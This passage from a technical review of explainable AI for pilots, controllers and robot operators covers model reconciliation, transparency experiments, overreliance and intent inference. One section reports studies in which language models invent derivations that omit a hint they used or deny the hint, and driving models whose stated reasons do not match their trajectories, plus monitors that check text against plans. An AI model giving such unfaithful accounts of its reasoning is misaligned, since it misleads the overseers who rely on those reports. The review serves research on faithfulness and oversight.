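The explanations described so far would be the same for every pilot, but a pilot who knows that B's runway is short and thinks the brakes are fine needs to hear only about the brakes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) compares explanations that ignore the listener's beliefs to a soliloquy. In the paper, the system has a model $M^R$ of the task, consisting of the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of each action. The person has a model $M^H$, which may differ. An explanation is needed when the plan $\pi^*$ is the best one in $M^R$ but not in $M^H$.

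The explanation is then a set of corrections to the person's model, all of them true in the system's model. The shortest one that makes the plan optimal for the person solves

$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\ |\widehat{M}\,\Delta\,M^H| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})=C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

where $\widehat{M}$ is the corrected model and $\Delta$ picks out the facts on which two models differ. $C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})$ is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in it.

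Suppose the pilot thinks the brakes are normal and scores B's runway at -1.5. A's runway is long enough that the brakes don't affect its score. The pilot also thinks A's weather is slightly worse than it is and scores it at -0.8. The pilot therefore prefers B, with a total of -3.0 against A's -4.3. Correcting only the weather would raise A to -4.0, still behind B, but correcting only the brakes would lower B to -5.0 and put A ahead. The shortest explanation is therefore that the brakes are weak, and the assistant need not mention the weather.

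A short explanation can stop making sense when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. A user who sees no need for the tucking learns that the robot can't drive without it, and the plan makes sense. If the user then learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan seems to lack a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. A longer version, the minimally monotonic explanation, remains valid whatever else the user learns about the robot.

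Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Several explanations may also be equally short, and people don't find them equally useful, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

A harder problem is that the method needs to know what the person believes, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume this is known. On the flight deck, the assistant would have to guess the pilot's beliefs from evidence such as the turn toward B. The pilot with the sick passenger has no false beliefs to correct but gives time more weight. Doubling that weight is enough to bring both airports to the same score, -6.0.

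### When the pilot corrects the system

Now suppose the assistant's database lists part of B's runway as closed for construction, but a controller has just told the pilot that all of it is open again. When the pilot enters this, B's runway score rises from -3.5 to -2.0 and its total from -5.0 to -3.5, so B now leads by 0.5.

The explanation has to change with the score. B now ranks first because its time advantage of 1.0 outweighs its remaining runway disadvantage of 0.5. The new counterfactual is that A would rank first again only if the runway weight more than doubled. A stored sentence about B's short runway would now be a reason against the assistant's recommendation.

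Here the person corrects the system. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a dialogue could update the system's model, but their algorithms change only the person's model. The new explanation should also show where the fact came from, for example "B, with the full runway open as you reported". A pilot who misheard the controller could then notice the mistake, and an operator who joined later could see that the ranking depends on a radio message.

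### How uncertainty should enter the reason

If the radio message was garbled, the assistant might put the chance that the whole runway is open at 50%. B's average total is then -4.25, and A leads by only 0.25. This small lead hides that A is ahead by 1.0 if part of the runway is closed, while B is ahead by 0.5 if the whole runway is open. A general confidence figure for A would hide this too, because it wouldn't show the pilot which fact was in doubt.

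A more useful display would read "A, unless B's full runway is open. Check with the tower". Waiting for the answer and then choosing the better airport gives an average score of -3.75, compared with -4.0 for choosing A now, so the call is worthwhile if the delay lowers the average score by less than 0.25. Averages can also hide a small chance of disaster, so the display should show the risk of running off the end of a runway on a separate line.

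### Why feature-importance maps seldom help

When a learned system has no meaningful parts to display, developers often use tools that estimate how much each input affected the recommendation. These tools produce a map highlighting the influential regions of an image, or a ranked list of the inputs from a table of data.

Miller gives the example of a program that identifies a bird in a picture as a crow. A map could correctly highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet, but it wouldn't help somebody who asks why the bird isn't a magpie, because magpies have all of those too. The useful answer is that a magpie has white colouring.

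The same thing happens with the airports. Flying time is the largest part of A's score, making up half of the total of -4.0, so a ranking of contributions would put it first. But flying time is the only factor on which A is worse than B. The pilot would see "flying time" highlighted beside the more distant airport and learn nothing about the runway.

Some of these tools fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near the current input. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows that the resulting estimates of importance can vary widely even with only one variable. It also questions whether such tools are useful to anyone except expert programmers looking for faults, so they may not help a pilot in the middle of a diversion.

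### Reasons that do not match the computation

In the diversion table, the recommendation and the reason come from the same numbers. Other systems produce them separately, so a reason can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what caused the output. EASA's guidance includes an objective on the validity of explanations, which the section on regulation covers.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cautious design for the control tower at Alicante's single-runway airport. A learned model estimates when each arriving aircraft will land, and an optimiser finds the order of arrivals and departures that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest. Hand-written rules then turn the result into text showing the controller when each aircraft should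 use the runway and, if two aircraft swap places, which one now goes first. The designers allow the controller less than ten seconds to understand this text, and up to a minute for a fuller version that includes the data behind the change.

The rules copy the optimiser's output, so the text should be consistent with it. But the text explains very little. It gives an expected runway time but not the reason two aircraft swapped places, which might be that one of them slowed down. A controller who wants the reason has to click for the details.

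A large language model can write a fuller reason, but nothing guarantees that the text describes how the model reached its answer. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests of these steps, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. The tester can ask for the answer without the steps, insert mistakes into them, reword them without changing their meaning, or replace them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the steps or with filler, the model didn't need them. The steps could still describe its reasoning accurately, so the tests are better at showing that the text was unnecessary than that it was false.

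More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers slip the correct answer into a question as a hint. Models often invent a derivation that leads to that answer and leave out the hint, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026). The survey also describes models that correct an error internally but leave it in their written steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models wrote that there was no hint, even though it had influenced their answers.

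Other findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, although the test used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the written steps also tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. If that holds for diversions, the written reason would be least trustworthy in easy cases, where the model can choose an airport without working through anything.

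*Position* (2026) describes a test that suits operational systems well, in which the tester changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The diversion table passes this test because B would win, with a total of -3.0, if its runway were as good as A's. A language model might cite a storm at B as its reason for recommending A. If it still recommends A after the tester deletes the storm from the data, the storm was not the deciding factor.

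### Driving models that state their reasons

Some driving models, which developers call vision-language-action models, output a short piece of reasoning along with a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The reasoning might be that the car should stop because a pedestrian is on a crossing. Developers present this text as an explanation of the driving.

Training can improve a driving model's written reasoning without making it match how the model drives. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a small version of their model, first rewarding reasoning that another AI model graded highly against a reference explanation. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for consistency between reasoning and trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers then added a reward for consistency. A program converted each trajectory into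 simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared them with the actions in the text. Consistency rose to 0.85 and the grade stayed at 4.5.

This reward covers the action but not its cause. If the car slows for a red light and the text says it slowed for a pedestrian, the consistency score is still perfect. The grade does take causes into account, but it measures whether the text gives a good reason for the manoeuvre, which may not be the actual reason the car made it.

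Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different kinds of information missing. Planning scores changed little without the written reasoning but fell sharply without data on the car's own motion and route. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning matched or beat the full version. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan. Because they compared separately trained models, their results can't show whether any one model's trajectory depends on the text it has just written.

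In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the written reasoning of four trained models affects their trajectories. They edited the reasoning and had each model compute its trajectory again. They then subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, the most powerful edit moved the trajectory about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the meaning averaged 3% of the camera effect. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 16%, so those two models depended more on having some text than on its content.

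Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning that specified left or right matched the trajectory. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance. A match doesn't show that the trajectory depends on the reasoning. AutoVLA's reasoning usually matches its trajectory even though editing the reasoning hardly affects the trajectory, probably because both follow from the same inputs, which include a driving instruction.

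The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may understate how often its trajectories match the directions it states. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the trajectory ended, but NVIDIA's list of manoeuvres includes the "nudge", a brief shift around an obstacle before the car returns to its position. A car could nudge left as stated and still finish slightly to the right of where it began. That would also fit the finding that "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of one centimetre apart.

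In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the reasoning from the camera images and ran the models again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the images. But the new trajectory did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the new text described.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell causes from things that are merely visible. At an intersection, a green light may be the reason a car proceeds, while a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car off to the side doesn't matter at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give about 46%. Accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well a model predicted trajectories (a correlation of -0.1), so good driving doesn't guarantee good explanations.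 With only 13 models, this is weaker evidence than Manalu and colleagues' edits, and it doesn't show whether a particular model uses its own reasoning.

Developers can also compare the text with the planned trajectory while the car is driving. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes monitors that flag or reject a mismatch, but notes that guaranteed limits on the car's behavior still come mainly from rule-based software outside the driving model. A monitor could stop a car from displaying "moving left" while it plans to move right. If the text said the car was slowing down for a pedestrian, the monitor would have to compute the plan again without the pedestrian and check whether the car would still slow down to detect a false cause.

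## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An explanation can accurately report how a system reached its recommendation and still make the operator's decision worse. If the assistant on the diversion flight recommends the wrong airport and shows its reasons, they may help the pilot find the mistake, or they may only make the recommendation look well founded. Experiments usually give people an adviser that is sometimes wrong, vary how much it displays, and count how often people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Explanations generally help people accept good advice, but their effect on whether people reject bad advice ranges from a large improvement to clear harm.

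### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on how much information to show operators follows the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes the model's three levels of information, which correspond to the three parts of Endsley's account of situation awareness.

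Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its goal and plan. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are. On the diversion flight, the route to A would be Level 1, and the difficulty of stopping on B's short runway with weak brakes would be Level 2. A Level 3 display might add that the aircraft should stop with 600 metres of A's runway to spare unless the wind changes.

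Chen and colleagues suggested that a display could skip the middle level, the reasoning, when an operator has very little time and might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the early experiments and found that nobody had tested this.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

An early test strongly supported the model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner offered a preferred Plan A and a fallback Plan B, and the student chose between them. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because the planner had not taken something into account,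 such as an intelligence report. The students received these reports themselves, so they had the information to catch the errors.

The simplest display gave only the plans. The next added reasons, in text and in a pie-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. The fullest also showed what the planner was unsure of, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The percentages below come from Bhaskara's review:

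| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With five right plans and three wrong ones, these rates imply that correct decisions rose from about 68% to 80% and then 86%. A participant who always accepted Plan A would have scored 62.5%. Reasons accounted for almost all the improvement in accepting good plans, while the uncertainty information did more to help people reject bad ones. Neither response time nor workload increased.

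The planner's supporting information was always accurate, so participants never had to spot a false reason. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display that separated predictions from uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but people took longer to decide, apparently because they had more to read. Tove Helldin and colleagues had similarly found in 2014 that showing operators how accurate and uncertain the sensor data were helped them classify targets but slowed them down. It also increased their workload.

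### When one more line is too much

A small addition to an explanation can cancel its benefit. In experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering radio messages. A software agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour.

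Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the age of the report eliminated this improvement, and participants who saw both reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw only the reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the age was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and a busy participant had no quick way to find out. Reading time is an unlikely cause, since the age added only a few words.

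In a second experiment, participants already had information about both routes, so RoboLeader's reasons brought little benefit. Performance suffered among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency.

Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a simulated robot that carries a squad's supplies. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour best when the display included the robot's predictions. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain, unlike in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Workload was the same with all four displays, and the choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in understanding.

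In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that such results do not yet validate the model. Designers have put different information at the same level, sometimes within one interface, so the experiments test particular displays more than the three levels. The model is still a useful checklist of what an operator might need.

### Control rooms and cockpits

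*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and other automation attached to individual parts of the plant. In the third, automation carried out the operating procedures and had its own display, and the crews showed no such benefit.

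The automated co-pilots and digital controllers described earlier are more like the procedure automation than like an interlock. When automation takes over procedures, it also changes the crew's roles and how its members work together, and a better display may not make up for that.

Hiding automation altogether can be disastrous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately hid a flight-control function called MCAS from pilots. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. There is therefore a much stronger case for telling pilots that a function exists and is active than for explaining its every decision.

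In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a display of the automation's state and reasons increased Army aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation. The 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. Automation could take over a task when a model predicted that the workload was too high. Asking the aviators before taking over a task did more for their understanding and trust than explaining the takeover. The simulation was simple, but its tasks competed for attention as cockpit tasks do, and the aviators had to monitor the explanations as well.

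Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such details selectively or on demand. But operators may not ask for the details when they need them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose how much detail an automated adviser for unmanned vehicles displayed. Participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were higher. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

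### Twelve seconds to decide

People get less from an explanation when they are under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated adviser's choice of unmanned vehicle. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline.

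The Alicante tower display allows a controller less than ten seconds to understand its text, and a pilot responding to a collision-avoidance command has even less time. In such cases, the operator has to learn the system's reasoning and limits in training, and the display can only help them recognise which situation they are in.

### A hundred recommendations

The share of correct decisions can rise while the outcome gets worse. In an invented example, an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

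| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Cost | 20 + (8 × 5) = 60 | 8 + (14 × 5) = 78 |

The last row assumes that rejecting a right recommendation costs one unit, perhaps a short delay, and that accepting a wrong one costs five. Explanations add six correct decisions but raise the total cost by 30%. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs $k$ units, the two totals are equal when

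$$20+8k=8+14k$$

which gives $k=2$. Explanations reduce the cost only if accepting a wrong recommendation is less than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. An operator who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than in either column, at a cost of 100.

Researchers therefore separate an operator's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to agree. Two measures from signal detection theory do this:

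$$d'=z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the operator is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a more negative $c$ means a stronger tendency to agree. In the example, explanations lower $d'$ from 0.93 to 0.76 and move $c$ from -0.21 to -0.90, so the operator is slightly worse at telling good advice from bad and agrees much more often.

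Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because an operator may accept a recommended action they would have chosen anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Max Schemmer and colleagues propose recording each person's decision before and after the advice, then measuring how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. However, asking for a decision first may itself change how people use the advice.

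### Why wrong advice gets through

A real experiment had a better result than the invented one, but a similar weakness. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes how 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with automated advice that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed which factors the advice was based on and how they affected each vehicle's score. If the advice did not account for rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map.

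With the fuller display, people accepted 91% of correct recommendations, up from 86% with the simpler display, and their correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7. They also reported a slightly lower workload. But they rejected only 73% of wrong recommendations, about the same as the 72% with the simpler display. At the costs in the invented example, the fuller display would lower the total cost per 100 missions from about 45 to 40, mainly because people rejected fewer correct recommendations.

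Half of the participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. This had no overall benefit. These participants rejected more wrong advice when confidence was lower, but also more right advice. Confidence information had worked better for pilots dealing with ice in a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by simply rejecting it.

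People also check less when an adviser is usually right. In a 2023 experiment by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable system, but not from a more reliable one. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) then examined recommendations separately from the supporting information. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, but left people worse at noticing when the displayed information was wrong. Without recommendations, people examined the information more closely, yet extra information did not significantly improve their choices. This complicates the argument for evaluative AI, since withholding recommendations made people more careful but less accurate.

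### Studies of AI explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), the best-known warning about AI explanations, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On some tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

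Language models were far weaker then, but similar results have been found with newer ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a large language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

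Clinicians can also be misled by a biased model, even when it explains its predictions. For a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when the model also explained them by highlighting parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and its explanations did not significantly reduce this drop, even though they could highlight irrelevant parts of the image.

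These written cases show that a clinician may fail to treat an odd explanation as a warning, though they do not show what happens to patients on a ward. A highlighted region marks where a model found something, but the clinician still has to work out whether the finding supports the diagnosis.

### Thinking first and checking cheaply

One way to reduce overreliance on advice is to make people think before they can use it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were only shown an explanation, but they still accepted some. They liked the most effective designs least,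 and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

A pilot with ten minutes to choose an airport could name a preference before seeing the assistant's, but ten seconds would be too short, and a compulsory wait would then be dangerous. Even with enough time, operators may come to resent this step if they usually end up agreeing with the system.

Another remedy is to make the advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI. Explanations made little difference in an easy maze, where people could check the answer themselves. In a hard maze, where tracing the route took much more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking easier. Explanations that were laborious to check helped less. People also relied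 less on wrong advice when they were paid more for correct answers.

### Persuasion or checking

Some researchers conclude that explanations mainly persuade, because people treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice is sound. Bansal and colleagues' results support this, as do Kim and colleagues' results for explanations without sources. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people accept more wrong advice and less able to tell it from right advice.

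Others hold that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, and that explanations help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments are the most direct evidence. Mercado and colleagues' results also fit this view, because participants could compare the planner's reasons with the reports they had received. The air traffic control experiment by Borst and colleagues fits too, because linking each unsafe zone to its aircraft helped people find faulty position data.

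The idea that explanations help when they let operators check a recommendation fits more of the evidence, including many of the failures. A highlighted word or patch of an X-ray is quick to read but does little to help the operator test the conclusion. The idea doesn't fully account, however, for Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, in which a missing rain symbol was a visible clue to the adviser's mistake, yet people caught no more errors. Being able to check a recommendation is not enough if the operator has no reason to think it needs checking.

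### People and AI together

Even with a helpful explanation, an operator and an AI together may do no better than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

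Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Stronger AI could therefore make losses more common, since people would have more good advice to overrule and fewer errors to catch. But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about a particular cockpit or control room, and operators often know things that the system does not.

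Participants in the study by Mercado and colleagues had such knowledge. The planner alone was right on 62.5% of missions, but people using its fullest display were right on about 86%. On the diversion flight, a short list of the factors behind the recommendation would show the pilot that the sick passenger is not among them. The pilot could then add the passenger's condition and ask for a new ranking, without having to find an error in the old one.

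## How a system infers the operator's goal from control inputs

A pilot can tell the assistant what has changed by entering the sick passenger's condition, but if the pilot only turns toward B, the assistant has to infer why. Estimating the goal behind an input is called intent inference. In most of the experiments, people steer a robot arm with a joystick and the goals are objects on a table, but the same calculation applies to aircraft and cars.

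### From an input to a belief

The system starts with a list of possible goals and a model of how a person pursuing each one would act. When an input arrives, it shifts probability toward the goals that made the input likely. Researchers call the resulting set of probabilities a belief. Bayes' rule gives the update:

$$P(g\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal and $u$ is the input. The prior $P(g)$ is the goal's probability before the input, and $P(u\mid g)$ is the probability that a person pursuing $g$ would give that input. The sum covers every goal $g'$ on the list, so the new probabilities add up to one. They become the priors for the next input.

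The usual model of the person is "noisily rational", meaning that people tend to choose inputs that serve their goal cheaply but sometimes don't:

$$P(u\mid g)\propto e^{-\beta\,C(u,g)}$$

$C(u,g)$ measures how poorly input $u$ serves goal $g$, for example by the distance still to cover afterwards. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks inputs with lower $C$. When $\beta$ is zero, the person acts at random, and when it is very high, they almost always pick the best input. Dividing by the total over all possible inputs turns the right-hand side into probabilities.

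Suppose a cup stands to the left of a robot hand and a tissue lies to the right, and the operator can push the joystick left or right. Pushing left costs 1 less than pushing right if the goal is the cup, and 1 more if it is the tissue. With $\beta=1$, a person who wants the cup pushes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$, and a person who wants the tissue does so with probability 0.27. If the two goals are equally likely at first, each left push multiplies the odds on the cup by $e^{\beta}$:

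| Left pushes | Belief in the cup, β = 1 | Belief in the cup, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

With $\beta=0.2$, the model gives a 45% probability to a push in the wrong direction, so three pushes in the same direction are weak evidence of the goal. A push to the right cancels the evidence from a push to the left. The inferred goal also depends on the prior. If this operator wants the tissue four times out of five, the probability that the goal is the cup is only 0.40 after one left push, even with $\beta=1$.

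### When the goal is missing from the list

Now the operator wants a phone just beyond the cup, but the system's list of goals still contains only the cup and the tissue. Three left pushes again give a belief of 0.95 in the cup. The phone can't receive any probability because it isn't on the list, so evidence for it counts toward the listed goal it most resembles.

Even an input that suits neither goal can lead the system to assign a high probability to one of them. Suppose the operator can also push up, toward a jar on a shelf. The cost of pushing up is 2 higher than that of the best push if the goal is the cup, and 3 higher if it is the tissue. Three upward pushes then bring the probability of the cup to 0.94, although a person who wanted the cup would push up only 9% of the time. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, and upward pushes are less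 unlikely if the goal is the cup than if it is the tissue.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure whether any known goal explains the input at all. Their method estimates $\beta$ together with the goal:

$$b'(g,\beta)\propto P(u\mid g,\beta)\,b(g,\beta)$$

where $b$ is the belief before the input and $b'$ the belief after it. If the inputs fit one goal well, high values of $\beta$ become probable for that goal. If they fit none, low values become probable for every goal, and the system can flag that it has no good explanation. In the jar example, a person pushing at random would push up three times in a row about 50 times as often as the model expects of a person who wants the cup.

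Bobu and colleagues tested this with preferences about how a robot should move, which the method treats like goals. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a cupboard to a table. The robot's model covered three preferences: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right preference. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the model did not cover, confidence was low for all three.

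From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the method inferred the laptop with high confidence. The same problem arises with the phone beyond the cup. Pushes to the left fit the cup well until the hand has passed it, so a measure of fit can't detect that the goal is the phone before then. Adding more goals to the list makes a missing one harder to detect, because some listed goal will nearly always fit a short series of inputs.

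The system also needs a response to inputs it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task could stop and ask, while an assistive robot could ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring the input is reasonable if someone has bumped the arm, but would be dangerous on the diversion flight, where the pilot may be reacting to something the assistant has no data about. Asking is safer when there is time, but frequent questions annoy people, and some goals, such as exactly where to put an object down, are hard to describe.

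In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot returns control to the person instead. It then observes how the person does the task without assistance, learns the new goal and adds it to its list. In tests, this method outperformed earlier ones when the person's goal was not on the list, and still worked well when it was. Returning control also suits a moving vehicle, which can't stop to ask, provided the operator notices that they have control.

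### Learning from a push

Operators can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. A simple controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to the planned path. In shared control, the person can change the motion for the moment, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that the robot's later behaviour stays the same. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should learn from the push. Its planner minimises a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and each push changes the weights:

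$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the current weights and $\theta'$ the new ones, $x_R$ is the planned path, and $x_D$ is that path bent in the direction of the push. $\Phi$ measures the features along a path, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If a push lowers the cup's average height from 30 centimetres to 20, the difference is -10 and the weight on height rises by $10\alpha$. The robot now penalizes height more, so it plans the rest of the path closer to the table and the person can let go.

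The formula treats every change the person makes as intended. Someone who twists the arm to hold the cup upright may also press it down a little, and the robot then learns to stay near the table. Bajcsy and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by letting each push change only one weight.

Bobu and colleagues compare the effort of a person's push with the smallest effort that would have changed a feature, such as a cup's height, by the same amount. A sideways push that lowers the cup slightly takes more effort than a straight downward push that lowers it as much, so it is weak evidence that the person cares about height. The less likely a known feature is to explain the push, the less the system changes its weights.

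In the experiment, 12 people corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot's model sometimes lacked the feature they were correcting. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's behaviour closer to the target than the older formula did, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the model included the feature, the two methods performed about equally. Participants did not rate the new method as better at completing the task, probably because the robot still couldn't learn a preference about a feature its model lacked.

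### Helping before the goal is clear

Many systems assist only after the probability of one goal has passed a threshold. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, start earlier, by choosing the motion with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

$P(g)$ is the current belief in goal $g$. $Q_g(a)$ is the cost of making motion $a$ now and then doing whatever is best for $g$. Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, the tissue is ahead and to the right, and the costs are as follows:

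| Motion | Cost if cup | Cost if tissue | Expected cost, no pushes | After one left push | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Left | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
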